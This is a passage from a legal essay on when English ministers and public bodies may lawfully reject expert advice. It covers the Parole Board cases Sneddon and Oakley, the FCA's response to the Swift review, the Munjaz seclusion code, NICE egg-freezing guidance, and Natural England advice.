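She kept the idea of particular advantage but treated it as a matter of degree. The greater the Board's advantage on a point, the less likely a minister who disagrees is to be acting rationally. A minister who disbelieves a prisoner whom the panel questioned and believed will probably struggle to defend his decision, but he will often succeed if he accepts the panel's facts and thinks the remaining risk too high for an open prison.

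| Judgment | The panel believed the prisoner | The panel accepted an expert's prediction | The panel thought the remaining risk acceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomas, 2011 | Very good reason to disagree | Minister may take his own view, with respect for the Board's | Minister may take his own view, with respect for the Board's |
| Chamberlain, 2022 | Very good reason | Very good reason, if the Board has an advantage | Minister may take his own view, with respect for the Board's |
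| Fordham in *Sneddon*, 2023 | Very good reason | Very good reason | Good reason |
| Carr, 2024 | Rationality; disagreement is hard to defend | Rationality; depends on who is better placed | Rationality; disagreement is often easy to defend |

Judges have also differed over how much the minister knows about risk. Thomas thought in 2011 that the minister had some expertise, but none superior to the Board's. Lady Carr criticised Fordham for overlooking the department's experience of managing prisoners and assessing their risk. That experience matters a good deal when the question is how closely the staff of an open prison can watch somebody, but less when it is how dangerous the prisoner is. The department's own psychologists and probation officers have usually given evidence to the panel already, so an official who rereads their reports learns nothing that the panel did not know.

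### *Bradley* and *Evans*

The prisoners argued that a minister should need cogent reasons to reject the Board's advice, as *Bradley* required for the Ombudsman's findings. Lady Carr replied that *Bradley* contains no general rule against a minister simply preferring his own view to an expert investigator's. Whether he may do so depends on the Act concerned, and the prison legislation allows it.

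This reading is fair because Sir John Chadwick had based the requirement on the Ombudsman's job of finding maladministration under the 1967 Act. The justice secretary is responsible for deciding where a prisoner should live, and he cannot do that without forming a view of the danger the prisoner poses.

The result is harder to reconcile with the two bodies' procedures. In *Evans*, Lord Neuberger gave more weight to conclusions reached after cross-examination than to those reached by studying documents in private. A parole panel lets lawyers question the witnesses, while the Ombudsman investigates in private. The Board's advice still receives less protection because of the Act under which the Board gives it. Other expert bodies therefore cannot rely on *Bradley* merely because they investigate thoroughly. They need some sign in their own legislation that Parliament wanted ministers to start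 from their conclusions.

*Evans* was the prisoners' other main authority. Rob Evans, a journalist at *The Guardian*, had asked in 2005 to see Prince Charles's letters to ministers. After hearing evidence, the Upper Tribunal ordered the government in 2012 to release those in which the prince was pressing his views. The Attorney General, Dominic Grieve, overrode the order under the Freedom of Information Act 2000, which required him to have "reasonable grounds" for thinking that the government had been entitled to refuse. He believed that the prince needed to be able to write to ministers in confidence as preparation for becoming king, an argument the tribunal had already rejected.

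Five Supreme Court judges ruled against Grieve in 2015. Lord Neuberger would not let an Attorney General override a court merely because he disagreed with it. Lord Mance and Lady Hale were less strict. They thought Grieve could weigh the public interest differently from the tribunal if he had solid reasons, but would need the clearest justification for contradicting its findings of fact or its rulings on the law. They held that he had not justified doing so. The government published the letters that May.

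Lady Carr rejected the comparison between the Parole Board's advice on transfers and *Evans*, which concerned the constitutional question of whether the executive could overrule a court's decision. The Board works much like a court, but in these cases it was giving advice. If Lord Neuberger's approach in *Evans* applied to the Board, a minister could hardly ever refuse a transfer. Counsel's *R (on the application of Harris) v Secretary of State for Justice* records that a prisoner serving life for murder had already failed with an argument based on an earlier stage of the *Evans* litigation.

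The Board's direction to release a prisoner is a decision, and a minister who objects has to persuade a judge that the Board acted unlawfully. In June 2026 Mrs Justice Eady dismissed the justice secretary's challenge to the release of Reginald Zenshen, who was serving a life sentence. Landmark Chambers' *Zenshen v Parole Board* reports that she applied a stringent test of rationality and gave considerable weight to the Board's expertise in assessing risk. Matrix Chambers' *High Court Rejects Secretary of State’s Challenge to Parole Board Decision* reports that Zenshen had already left prison when the minister brought the claim, and that ministers can now make the Board refer release decisions to the High Court.

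A minister can reject the Board's view that a prisoner is safe enough for an open prison much more easily than its view that he is safe enough to release, although a mistake about release could do more harm. The difference comes from who has the power to decide and has little to do with how well the Board predicts risk.

### Sneddon's monitoring and Oakley's stalking

Robert Sneddon was 71 when the Court of Appeal ruled, and had spent 41 years in custody. He was serving life sentences for rape, including the rape of children. Between 2006 and 2014 the prison service sent him to open prisons four times, for about four and a half years in total, and cut short each stay. In February 2022 the Parole Board recommended moving him to an open prison again.

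The minister gave more weight than the panel had to signs that Sneddon was managing the impression he made and playing down his risk factors. He also pointed to Sneddon's past willingness to take risks, and thought Sneddon would need closer monitoring than was suitable in an open prison. Fordham objected that the panel had found little evidence of any current concern about risk-taking and had suggested how staff could monitor him. Lady Carr answered that "little evidence" did not mean no concern, and that the minister knew more about how to use prison staff. The minister and the panel mostly disagreed about how much particular facts mattered, which her ruling largely leaves to ministers.

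In Oakley's case, the department had obtained evidence from Martin Fisher, a senior prison psychologist, that the panel never had. When the department first produced a statement from him in 2022, Chamberlain would not admit it because Fisher had written it more than a year after the refusal under challenge. Once Chamberlain had quashed that refusal, the minister could use Fisher's advice in making a new decision.

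Fisher had worked as a forensic psychologist in the prison service since 1988, and the department sought advice from his team of 27 staff at five prisons. The team thought Oakley's offending involved stalking former partners as well as controlling them. Fisher proposed an assessment called a Stalking Risk Profile to separate the risks Oakley had already worked on from those that still needed attention. The minister decided that Oakley had to complete the profile in a closed prison before any move.

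Lady Carr said that it was the minister who had the "distinct advantage" on this point. She noted that the Board later came to a similar view. In November 2023 a panel preparing Oakley's next review said that an assessment of his stalking behaviour was essential to understanding his risk.

Oakley would probably have lost under the stricter tests too. Fordham had accepted that new information could justify a refusal, and even the High Court's test in *Bradley* made an exception for fresh evidence. Only Sneddon's appeal really depended on which test the court chose.

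Oakley's case shows how a department can gain the advantage by asking its own specialists to study the point on which it disagrees with the Board. That may produce better decisions, as it seems to have done here. But the ruling does not require a minister to send the new evidence back to the Board first, where the prisoner's lawyer and the panel could question the specialists. Ministers can also receive new information that nobody commissioned. In the High Court case *Tompson, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State for Justice* (2025), the Board's recommendation reached the minister just as further material about the prisoner's alleged conduct came to light. She considered both before refusing the move.

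### Does the minister still need a good reason?

In *A confused approach to irrationality*, Gabriel Tan, then training as a barrister, argued that the Court of Appeal had contradicted itself. The court, he pointed out, accepted that a minister's disagreement with the Board is harder to defend where the Board has an advantage, but told judges not to ask whether the minister had a good reason for disagreeing. Tan thought judges could not sensibly review a decision to depart from advice without asking this, because if they ignored the minister's reasons they would have nothing to assess. Lady Carr herself had concluded that the minister gave "sound reasons" in Oakley's case.

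Tan also thought Lady Carr's complaint about the breadth of Fordham's rule missed the point. Fordham may have required a very good reason on too many questions, but a court could have kept the rule and applied it to fewer of them, especially as Lady Carr had herself suggested that the Board might have no special advantage in assessing the risk of moving a prisoner to an open prison.

The best reply is that a judge can examine the minister's reasons without treating the recommendation as the default. Suppose a panel recommends moving a prisoner and the minister refuses because he wants the prisoner to complete another assessment first. Under Fordham's rule, the judge asks whether that is a good enough reason to depart from the advice. Under Lady Carr's, the judge asks whether a reasonable minister who had considered the advice carefully could have refused. Such a minister might accept everything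 the panel found and still be more cautious than the panel.

In *Charles Smith v The Secretary of State for Justice*, Ockelton (2025), a deputy High Court judge, took the ruling to mean that a recommendation is "merely advice, not a provisional decision". He wrote that he was therefore not looking for good reasons for departing from it.

This answers Tan fairly well on the final decision but less well on particular findings. If the panel questioned a prisoner and believed him, a minister who disbelieves him will almost certainly lose in court unless the minister can point to something the panel missed or misunderstood. It then makes little practical difference whether the judge says the minister lacked a good reason or was irrational.

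### After *Sneddon*

On 25 February 2025 the Supreme Court refused Sneddon and Oakley permission to appeal (Supreme Court case page, *Secretary of State for Justice (Respondent) v Sneddon and another (Appellants)*, 2025). High Court judges therefore have to apply the Court of Appeal's ruling, but some have been stricter with ministers than others.

Charles Smith was a category A prisoner serving life sentences for rape. The experts agreed that he had completed the main work on reducing his risk. The prison psychologists wanted him to practise what he had learned in a special unit before he moved to an open prison. A psychologist instructed for Smith and the probation officer who had known him for over 18 years thought this unnecessary. The Board's panel heard both sides, explained why it preferred the second view and recommended moving him straight to an open prison. The minister refused,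 partly because Smith had not gone to the unit.

Ockelton thought the minister was entitled to note the experts' disagreement, and that a case on which authoritative experts differ is unlikely to be "wholly persuasive". That follows from the policy's wording, but it gives little weight to the panel's resolution of the disagreement. Chamberlain had considered panels well suited to resolving such disagreements. If other judges follow Ockelton, one respected dissenter on the prison staff may often be enough to support a refusal.

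Prisoners can still win when the minister misreads the evidence. No5 Chambers' *High Court quashes a decision to refuse a prisoner to be transferred* (2026) describes the case of a prisoner, Harvey, who had admitted his offence more than twenty years earlier because someone told him that denying it might harm his chances of release, and had then withdrawn the admission. When he later spoke of survivor's guilt, the minister treated his account as inconsistent and concluded that this affected his risk. Judge Jarman quashed the refusal to transfer him because this was not a reasonable interpretation of what Harvey had said, and neither the Board nor any of the professionals had read it that way.

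Simon Goldsmith has twice successfully challenged a minister's refusal to move him to an open prison. The Parole Board recommended the move in August 2023, and the minister refused that November. Judge Claire Jackson quashed that refusal, finding that the Board had a particular advantage in understanding how Goldsmith's diagnosis and personality affected the risks he posed. The minister refused again in February 2025.

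On 26 June 2026 Andrew Kinnier KC, sitting as a deputy High Court judge, held that the second refusal was unlawful because it had the same flaw as the first. The second refusal mentioned that a court had quashed the earlier one, but did not address Jackson's conclusion about the Board's advantage. No5 Chambers, whose barrister represented Goldsmith, quotes Kinnier as saying that if the minister thought the Board had no such advantage, "the decision did not explain why".

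This restores some of what Tan feared the Court of Appeal had discarded, since the minister had to address the Board's advantage as well as reach a tenable view of the risk. But Kinnier relied heavily on another judge having already identified that advantage, so a minister who fails to mention it in a first refusal may not face the same difficulty.

Goldsmith then asked for an order requiring the minister to decide again within 21 days. Kinnier (2026), in *Goldsmith, R (on the application of) v Secretary of State for Justice*, quashed the refusal but would not set the deadline. The Board's advice was nearly three years old, and the prison service had meanwhile moved Goldsmith from category B to category C. The judge thought it better for the minister to wait for new advice from the Board, which was due to review the case on 28 August 2026.

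## The Swift review: an adviser with no statutory role

The Parole Board and the Parliamentary Ombudsman both work under Acts of Parliament, and judges have used those Acts to decide how easily a minister may reject the two bodies' conclusions. Public bodies also take advice from people with no statutory role, such as a barrister they appoint to review a scandal. In March 2025 the High Court decided what the law requires of a public body that commissions such a review and then rejects its main criticism. The body was the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates banks, but the same law applies to ministers.

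### A scheme that left out a third of the sales

From 2001, banks sold tens of thousands of "interest rate hedging products" to small and medium-sized businesses, often as protection against a rise in the interest on their loans. When rates fell to historic lows after the financial crisis, many customers found that the products kept them paying well above the market rate, and that they would have to pay a very large fee to leave early. By 2012 some were going bankrupt, and newspapers and MPs were pressing the FCA's predecessor, the Financial Services Authority (FSA), to act.

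The FSA decided to negotiate compensation with the banks because using its legal powers would have taken longer and it had little proof yet of how widespread the mis-selling was. In June 2012 it proposed that the banks review their sales to all "private customers", the class that its rules protected most. Some banks wanted to leave out customers who could look after themselves, and the FSA agreed before the end of the month.

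According to the High Court's judgment in *APPG v FCA* (2025), the deal excluded a business as "sophisticated" if it met two of three conditions: a turnover above £6.5 million, a balance sheet above £3.26 million, or more than 50 employees. A family hotel with 60 staff and a building worth £4 million would have been excluded, even if its owners knew nothing about derivatives. A bank could also exclude a smaller customer by showing that the customer had understood the product. In January 2013, after the banks and the Treasury raised concerns, the FSA agreed to count the size of a customer's whole corporate group and to exclude any customer whose products had a combined face value above £10 million.

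These tests excluded 10,577 of the 30,784 sales. The banks paid about £2.2 billion on the others. The FCA later estimated that between 11 and 33 per cent of the excluded sales might have been mis-sold, with uncompensated losses of between £200 million and £3 billion.

### What Swift found

The Commons Treasury Committee recommended a review in 2015, and in June 2019 the FCA appointed John Swift, a leading competition barrister, to carry it out. The review cost £8.6 million. Under its terms of reference, the review was meant to identify lessons and could not be used to reopen the scheme.

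Swift agreed with the FSA that a voluntary deal was a reasonable way to help the customers it covered. But he thought that excluding the others without adequate justification or consultation was "a serious regulatory error". The banks had owed the same duties to every private customer, so the regulator needed well-evidenced grounds for helping only some of them. The FSA had considered this only very briefly. It had not worked out how the tests would affect businesses, or whether a customer's size was any guide to its understanding. The tests were also lopsided, since a bank could argue that a small customer was sophisticated, but a large customer could not argue that it was unsophisticated.

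Swift told MPs, in evidence published as the Treasury Committee's *The Swift Review* (2022), that the FCA had given him more than a million documents, but none of those written at the time explained why the FSA had changed its mind in June 2012. He asked every former FSA official who would speak to him, and got no answer.

The FCA published Swift's report on 14 December 2021, together with its response. The FCA accepted most of his 21 recommendations and admitted "clear shortfalls in processes, governance and record keeping" (FCA, 2021). But it maintained that the exclusion had been reasonable and refused to seek more compensation from the banks.

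### Is disagreement enough?

A group of MPs and peers, the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Fair Banking, sought judicial review. The FCA disagreed with Swift's conclusion but did not say it was unreasonable. In June 2023 Mr Justice Fordham gave the group permission to proceed, because he thought it arguable that disagreement alone was not enough to reject the conclusion. The FCA had wanted someone independent and expert to judge what its predecessor had done. If it could then prefer its own opinion, the review would seem to have served little purpose.

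Before the banking case was heard in December 2024, the Court of Appeal in *Sneddon* rejected Fordham's stricter test for rejecting the Parole Board's advice. Mr Justice Freedman, who heard the banking case, thought that ruling applied even more strongly to Swift, because the FCA had appointed him without any statutory framework and had not agreed to be bound by his findings. There was no presumption that the FCA would follow the review, and it did not need a cogent reason to reject a finding. Its decision only had to be rational, and it could rationally disagree with a reasonable reviewer.

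By the trial, the parliamentary group had softened its argument. It said that the FCA needed cogent reasons as a practical matter rather than under a separate legal test, because no sensible regulator would dismiss such a thorough report without them. Freedman accepted that the report's quality was relevant to whether the FCA had acted rationally. He added that a body will naturally want to explain away criticism of itself, and may be biased without knowing it, even if most of its staff have changed. He therefore examined the FCA's reasons with particular care.

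The claim would probably have failed even under *Bradley*, because no Act gave Swift a role like the Ombudsman's. But like the Ombudsman, and unlike the Parole Board, Swift was investigating the organisation that would decide what to do with his findings. Freedman dealt with the danger this created by examining the reasons more closely, without raising the standard they had to meet.

### The reasons that satisfied the judge

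Most of the FCA's defence concerned the FSA's bargaining position in 2012. At least some of the banks insisted on leaving out sophisticated customers. If the FSA had walked away, it might have had to resume talks from a weaker position while more businesses failed. It could rationally have preferred a guaranteed deal for two-thirds of the sales to an uncertain one for all of them. Company law and the financial ombudsman scheme also used size as a rough guide to who needed protection, and the Financial Services and Markets Act required the regulator to consider customers' differing experience.

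Swift had already heard the FCA's argument that there was no evidence the banks would have agreed to a wider scheme, and it had not convinced him. He told the Treasury Committee that there could be no such evidence, because the FSA had never insisted on a wider scheme. His reasoning was logically stronger than the FCA's, but it did not help the claimants in court, who had to show that the FCA's view was irrational. Freedman noted that there was no evidence of what would have happened if the FSA had refused the banks' terms. This uncertainty had made Swift doubt the FSA's decision, but it also made the FCA's defence of that decision harder to challenge.

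The argument about bargaining is also weaker for January 2013 than for June 2012. By January the FSA had checked 173 sales to unsophisticated customers in a pilot and found that more than 90 per cent broke at least one of its rules, but it still narrowed the scheme further.

The FCA had separate reasons for doing nothing in 2021, whoever was right about 2012. Some of the sales were twenty years old, documents had gone and memories had faded. Investigating thousands of sales one by one would also have taken staff away from more recent victims. Freedman found the effect of delay incontrovertible. The court would probably have upheld this part of the FCA's decision even if it had required cogent reasons for rejecting Swift's finding, because this part concerned the remedy and Swift had not recommended one. He told MPs that recommending one would have been well beyond his remit.

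The FCA's board paper had said there was "considerable force" in the argument that the 2012 agreements prevented it from demanding more money. The judge, Freedman, doubted this because the agreements expressly allowed the regulator to take other regulatory action. But the mistake did not make the decision unlawful, because the passage of time and the other reasons were enough to support it.

### Missing records

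Freedman called the criticisms of the FSA's records significant. Most of the FCA's witnesses had not worked there in 2012, and there was an obvious risk that they were inventing a justification after the event. In February 2021, an official in the FCA's own risk and compliance division had written that he could find no analysis of why the test was needed and didn't think there should have been a test. The judge treated this as one view from an early stage of the FCA's thinking.

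He did not regard the poor records as fatal, partly because enough documents survived to show the course of the negotiations. It was also far too late to challenge the 2012 agreement, so the claimants were challenging the 2021 refusal, for which the FCA had documented its thinking fairly well. If a prompt challenge to the original exclusion had gone to trial, the lack of any written reason would have been much more dangerous for the FSA. Several customers tried to bring one in 2013, but a judge refused them permission.

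The group also complained that the FCA had published its refusal on the same day as Swift's report, which gave excluded customers no chance to use his findings to change its mind. The FCA's staff had worked from drafts, and its board had considered the matter on 30 September, two months before Swift delivered the report. No Act required the FCA to consult on this decision. Freedman held that the common law would impose a duty to consult only if failing to do so were conspicuously unfair. He found that it was not, because the FCA already knew what the customers would say. This is a little harsh on the customers, because although the FCA knew they were unhappy, they had not yet seen the most authoritative statement of their case.

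The group did not announce an appeal when it closed its fundraising campaign, *The FCA must make banks compensate victims of financial mis-selling*, in August 2025, and it does not appear to have appealed since.

### The Prime Minister's adviser on conduct

An earlier case concerned a different kind of adviser without statutory powers. In 2020 civil servants accused the Home Secretary, Priti Patel, of shouting and swearing at them. The Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, asked Sir Alex Allan, his independent adviser on ministers' interests, whether she had broken the Ministerial Code, the standards that prime ministers issue for their ministers. The Code says that bullying is inconsistent with it. Allan advised that some of her behaviour could be described as bullying in its effect on individuals, and that she had therefore breached the Code, "even if unintentionally". Johnson announced that she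 had not breached it.

The FDA, a civil servants' union, argued that Johnson must have thought bullying required intent. In *R (FDA) v Prime Minister* (2021), the High Court held that whether a minister keeps her job is a political question that judges cannot rule on. But the court could decide what "bullying" meant in the Code, and it held that a person can bully without intending or noticing the harm.

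The union still lost, because the court concluded that Johnson had not used the wrong definition. In his statement, he did not expressly disagree with Allan about the bullying. The court read him as meaning either that it would not be right to record a breach given everything else, including Patel's apology, or that her conduct did not justify a sanction such as dismissal. That reading was generous to him, since he had plainly said that she did not breach a Code under which bullying "will not be tolerated". The judges declined to say whether his words were apt.

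The ruling therefore does not settle whether a prime minister may reject such an adviser's finding outright. After the banking case, he would probably need only a rational basis for disagreeing. His decision would be easier to challenge if he had misread the Code, because a judge can correct a misreading of a published standard without deciding whether the adviser was right about the facts.

### Are such reviews pointless?

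The FCA's use of Swift's report gives some support to the cynical view. The FCA welcomed his finding that a voluntary deal was reasonable and quoted his description of it as a "bird in the hand", but rejected his conclusion about the excluded customers, who received nothing from the review or the litigation.

Freedman replied that the money was not wasted, because the FCA had accepted most of the recommendations. The FCA promised that future decisions on compensation schemes would be supported by objective evidence and proper records, and that it would consult where this was "possible and appropriate". A customer left out of a later scheme could rely on those promises in court, although the promise to consult would be hard to enforce because of its qualifications. The review also gave the FCA's critics a second chance to sue, because the FCA's response to it was a new decision. They had missed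 their opportunity to challenge the 2012 agreement, but both Fordham and Freedman rejected the argument that challenging the response was an abuse of the court's process.

Much of the report's remaining influence was political. It revealed evidence that the Treasury had pressed the FSA to limit the cost to the banks, which The Independent reported as ministers urging the regulator to be lenient with them. Swift told the Treasury Committee that his evidence supported the conclusion that there had been such pressure, though he believed the regulator had made its own decision. MPs could question him about this in public, but they could not order the FCA to pay anyone without passing an Act.

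Courts have ruled against the government for rejecting the advice of some other reviews, but only where the rejection broke another law. In 2018 the government commissioned Wendy Williams to review the Windrush scandal, in which the Home Office had mistreated Commonwealth migrants who had lived in Britain for decades. It accepted all 30 of her recommendations, then abandoned three. Davies (2024) reports that the High Court ruled it unlawful to abandon two of them, which were to appoint a migrants' commissioner and to review the immigration inspector's role. The court gave three grounds, one of which was that the decision indirectly discriminated against the scandal's victims, contrary to the European Convention on Human Rights. The excluded bank customers had no comparable right.

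A stricter rule might also have led regulators to commission fewer reviews, or to set narrower terms for them, to avoid having to justify every disagreement to a judge's satisfaction. Freedman left open the possibility that a body could agree in advance to adopt a reviewer's conclusions. Few are likely to do so, and a regulator might struggle to make such a promise lawfully, because Parliament gave the power to decide to the regulator, not the reviewer.

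## Duties to have regard: codes, clinical guidelines and wildlife advice

The Financial Conduct Authority could reject John Swift's criticism simply because it disagreed with him, since no Act gave his review any standing. Parliament often gives expert advice standing, usually by requiring a decision-maker to "have regard" to it. The decision-maker can normally still give the advice little weight, but in cases about psychiatric hospitals, NHS funding and wildlife, judges have asked public bodies for cogent reasons before they depart from expert guidance. One judge went further and held that a health body could not reject a national guideline merely because it disagreed about the science.

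### Locked rooms at Ashworth

Ashworth Hospital on Merseyside, one of England's three high-security psychiatric hospitals, sometimes secludes violent patients, confining them alone in a room to protect other people. The Mental Health Act 1983 requires the health secretary to issue a code of practice to guide hospitals, after consulting the bodies concerned and laying the code before Parliament. The 1999 code called for a doctor to review the need for seclusion every four hours. Ashworth introduced its own policy in December 2002.

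| Time in seclusion | Doctors' reviews under the code | Doctors' reviews at Ashworth |
|---|---|---|
| First 12 hours | Every 4 hours | Every 4 hours |
| Rest of the first day | Every 4 hours | One, at 24 hours |
| Days 2 to 7 | 6 a day | 2 a day |
| Day 8 onwards | 42 a week | 3 a week |

Nurses at Ashworth still had to record an observation every 15 minutes and review the seclusion every two hours, and a manager reviewed it daily from the eighth day.

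The hospital had secluded a patient, Mr Munjaz, four times in 2001 and 2002, once for 18 days. He challenged the policy but did not allege that the reduced reviews had harmed him. The Court of Appeal ruled in his favour, holding that a hospital could depart from the code for a particular patient, or for a group of patients who shared well-defined characteristics, but not as a general policy. The House of Lords reversed that decision by three to two in *R (on the application of Munjaz) v Mersey Care NHS Trust* (2005).

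The 1983 Act contained no express duty to have regard to the code until Parliament added one in 2007, but the health secretary's lawyers accepted that the Act implied such a duty. Lord Hope thought a duty to have regard was too weak a description for a document that had been through consultation and Parliament. Lord Bingham called the code guidance rather than instruction, but "much more than mere advice". A hospital could depart from it only for cogent reasons, and a court should examine those reasons as closely as the importance of the subject required. The Court of Appeal used the phrase "cogent reasons" about the Ombudsman three years later in *Bradley*.

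Ashworth satisfied the majority with detailed statements from four psychiatrists and two senior nurses. They explained that the code was written for mental hospitals in general, and did not cover the most dangerous patients in the country or those who needed seclusion for more than a few days. In Ashworth's experience such patients changed slowly, and staff needed time to find out whether an apparent improvement would last. Even the Mental Health Act Commission, an official watchdog that opposed the policy, conceded that the code was perhaps written on the assumption that seclusion would normally end within three days. Lord Bingham added that Parliament had left the final decision to the people responsible for the patients.

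Ashworth had failed the test in 2000, when a High Court judge ruled that no reasonable authority could have adopted the review arrangements in an earlier version of its procedure.

Lord Steyn dissented. He thought Parliament had wanted minimum safeguards for extremely vulnerable people, and that if Ashworth could replace 42 reviews a week with three, other hospitals could do the same. Lord Brown dissented on narrower grounds. He agreed with the majority that the 1983 Act let Ashworth adopt its own policy, but objected under the European Convention on Human Rights, which allows interference with private life only "in accordance with the law". He thought a policy that a hospital could change whenever it liked did not count as law. He mentioned a patient who had spent nearly nine years in seclusion at Ashworth and then moved to Rampton, another high-security hospital, where no period of seclusion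 had lasted as long as eight hours. The European Court of Human Rights nevertheless rejected Munjaz's complaint in 2012.

Lord Brown also explained how the majority's test of "cogent reasons" differed from the Court of Appeal's test of a "good reason". If there are two reasonable views about how to manage seclusion, and the code reflects one of them, the Court of Appeal would have made the hospital follow the code. The majority let the hospital act on the other view, provided it could justify its choice.

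### Egg freezing in Kent

Elizabeth Rose, aged 25, had severe Crohn's disease, an inflammation of the bowel. Her doctors recommended a bone marrow transplant with chemotherapy that would probably make her infertile. Thanet Clinical Commissioning Group, which paid for NHS care in her part of Kent at the time, refused her request to spend £4,050 on freezing her eggs first.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) evaluates treatments for the NHS. Regulations oblige local health bodies to comply with some of its recommendations, but not with its general clinical guidelines, such as the one on fertility. In the High Court case *Rose, R (on the application of) v Thanet Clinical Commissioning Group* (2014), Mr Justice Jay held that the group still had an implied duty to have regard to such a guideline when it set its general policy. The regulations also required the group to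 give reasons for any policy of not funding a treatment, and he inferred that those reasons had to include why it was not following NICE.

NICE had recommended since 2004 that doctors offer egg freezing to women in Rose's position but warn them that the technique had "very limited success". In February 2013 it reviewed the newer evidence, repeated the recommendation and dropped the warning. It classed the recommendation as strong, meaning it was confident that the treatment would do most patients more good than harm and be cost-effective.

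A panel advising the Kent health bodies disagreed that October. It discussed a single trial, in which 38 per cent of women became pregnant with eggs frozen by a new rapid method, compared with 13 per cent using the older, slower method. The panel thought these rates were probably inflated, because the women were healthier than patients facing chemotherapy and the clinics were unusually experienced. It concluded that evidence for such patients was lacking. Thanet and its neighbours adopted a policy against paying for egg freezing from April 2014.

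Jay held the new policy unlawful because the group's only reason for it was disagreement with NICE about the state of medical science. He relied on *Fisher*, a 1997 case about beta-interferon, then a new drug for multiple sclerosis. The government had sent health authorities a circular on how to introduce the drug. One authority held back because it thought the drug needed more testing. The court ruled that the authority could have treated its own situation as an exception to national policy, but could not disregard the policy merely because it opposed it.

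Jay admitted that he had wavered on this point, so he gave a second ground in case a higher court disagreed. He reasoned that NICE obviously knew that researchers tend to recruit healthy volunteers and work in leading clinics, and must have allowed for this. The panel had therefore offered no real reason to think NICE mistaken. It had also left out two other trials that NICE had used, and had not tried to answer NICE's case for making the recommendation a strong one, so he called the panel's conclusion irrational.

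The group could have given other reasons for refusing to pay. It had a legal duty to break even each year, and could have said that it preferred to spend the money on hip operations. That would have been a decision about priorities and would not have contradicted NICE's view of egg freezing. Saying that egg freezing was poor value would have been riskier, because NICE had considered cost-effectiveness too. The group might also have relied on a practical local difficulty. NICE thought clinics should offer the rapid method only where they already had it, so a district whose clinics used only the slow method could have argued that its patients would do worse than NICE expected. Ashworth gave reasons of this kind when it argued that the code had not been written with patients like its own in mind.

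Jay's second ground is sounder than his first. A flat rule against scientific disagreement is hard to reconcile with *Munjaz*, in which the Lords let a hospital choose between competing professional opinions. The rule would also work badly if a large new trial contradicted a guideline that NICE had not yet revised. Under the second ground, a health body could disagree with NICE if it had new evidence, but not if it merely repeated doubts NICE had already considered.

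Rose still lost, because the group had refused her under its 2009 policy, which she did not challenge, and the staff who handled individual requests could consider only whether her case was clinically exceptional. Since Jay's criticisms of the new policy did not decide her claim, later judges are freer to depart from them.

### Natural England's opinion

Natural England advises the government and other public bodies on wildlife. Under the Conservation of Habitats and Species Regulations 2017, an authority must assess any project likely to have a significant effect on one of the most strictly protected sites. It must consult Natural England and have regard to its advice. The authority may then approve the project only if it is satisfied beyond reasonable scientific doubt that the project will not harm the site, or if there is no alternative and an overriding public interest requires the project.

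The Court of Appeal's *The Queen (on the application of Ronald Wyatt) v Fareham Borough Council* (2022) summarises the case law. An authority can be expected to give Natural England's advice significant weight, and may lawfully disagree only for cogent reasons. Judges review such disagreements under the ordinary test of rationality, without the closer scrutiny they reserve for fundamental rights and constitutional principles. *Munjaz* also refers to cogent reasons, but judges scrutinise a seclusion policy, the subject of that case, more closely than a housing development.

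In most of the cases behind this rule, the authority had done what Natural England advised, and an objector or landowner was complaining about it:

- *Shadwell Estates* (2013) concerned a Norfolk council's plan for building around Thetford, near the habitat of a rare bird, the stone curlew. The judge said that an authority would need "cogent and compelling reasons" to depart from Natural England's view. The council had followed that view, and the landowner's challenge failed.
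- The High Court's *R. (on the application of Christopher Prideaux) v Buckinghamshire County Council* (2013) concerned a waste-burning plant whose access road would cross the habitat of bats and great crested newts. Natural England had withdrawn its objection, and the council's own ecology adviser was content with the plans for replacing lost habitat. That was enough for the judge, although an insect charity still objected.
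- In *Smyth* (2015), about housing near the Exe estuary in Devon, a planning inspector had accepted Natural England's view that the proposed measures would prevent harm from extra visitors. The Court of Appeal upheld the permission.
- *Wyatt* itself was about eight houses whose waste water would add nitrogen to the Solent. The council had calculated the nitrogen by Natural England's method, with a 20 per cent margin for safety, and the court upheld its decision.

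Prideaux's case also shows that Natural England can make mistakes. It had granted licences for works affecting the bats and newts, then conceded that it had not considered alternatives fully enough. A court quashed the licences by consent, but the council's planning permission remained in force.

Only *Akester* (2010) involved a real departure from the advice. The ferry company Wightlink wanted to run larger ships between Lymington and the Isle of Wight, past protected mudflats and saltmarsh, and the law made it responsible for assessing the effects. Natural England advised that harm could not be ruled out. Wightlink relied on its own consultants, who disagreed, and started the service. The High Court ruled against the company, holding that it needed cogent and compelling reasons to depart from Natural England's advice.

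These cases therefore show more about how safe it is to follow Natural England than about which reasons would justify overruling it. Those reasons probably depend largely on whether the authority is less or more cautious than Natural England. An authority that wants to build despite a warning has to remove every reasonable scientific doubt, which is difficult while the national expert body still has one. A more cautious authority only has to show that its own doubt is reasonable.

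### After the Parole Board ruling

Lady Carr's 2024 ruling on the Parole Board limited *Bradley* to the Act it concerned, so it is unclear whether other requirements to give cogent reasons still apply.

*Munjaz* still requires hospitals to have cogent reasons for departing from the code of practice under the Mental Health Act 1983. The Court of Appeal cannot overrule the House of Lords, and in any case Lord Bingham based the requirement on the way the Act provides for the code. Lady Carr also started from the legislation.

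The Natural England cases are very probably still good law too. The regulations require authorities to consult Natural England and forbid them to approve a project while reasonable doubt remains, whereas the prison legislation leaves transfers to the minister. The Court of Appeal in *Wyatt* was already applying ordinary rationality, and seems to have meant that a rational authority does not dismiss the national expert's advice without a solid reason. Lady Carr similarly accepted that disagreement becomes harder to defend as the adviser's advantage grows.

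*Rose* is more open to challenge. Jay thought it arguable that the NHS regulations allowed rational disagreement with NICE, and a health body would now cite Lady Carr's judgment in support of that argument. His second ground should stand, because a demonstrable flaw of reasoning has always made a decision unlawful.

### Sugar beet and bees

Aphids spread a group of diseases called virus yellows, which cut the yield of sugar beet. Farmers can protect seedlings by sowing seed coated with Cruiser SB, which contains a neonicotinoid insecticide that is toxic to bees even in small quantities. The European Union banned outdoor use of the chemical in 2018, and the ban stayed in force in Britain after Brexit. But article 53 of the pesticides regulation allows the environment secretary to authorise a banned product for up to 120 days in special circumstances, where this appears necessary because of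 a danger that no other reasonable means can contain. Ministers used this power for Cruiser SB every year from 2021 to 2024. Farmers could use the product only if the aphid forecast passed a set threshold, which it did every year except 2021.

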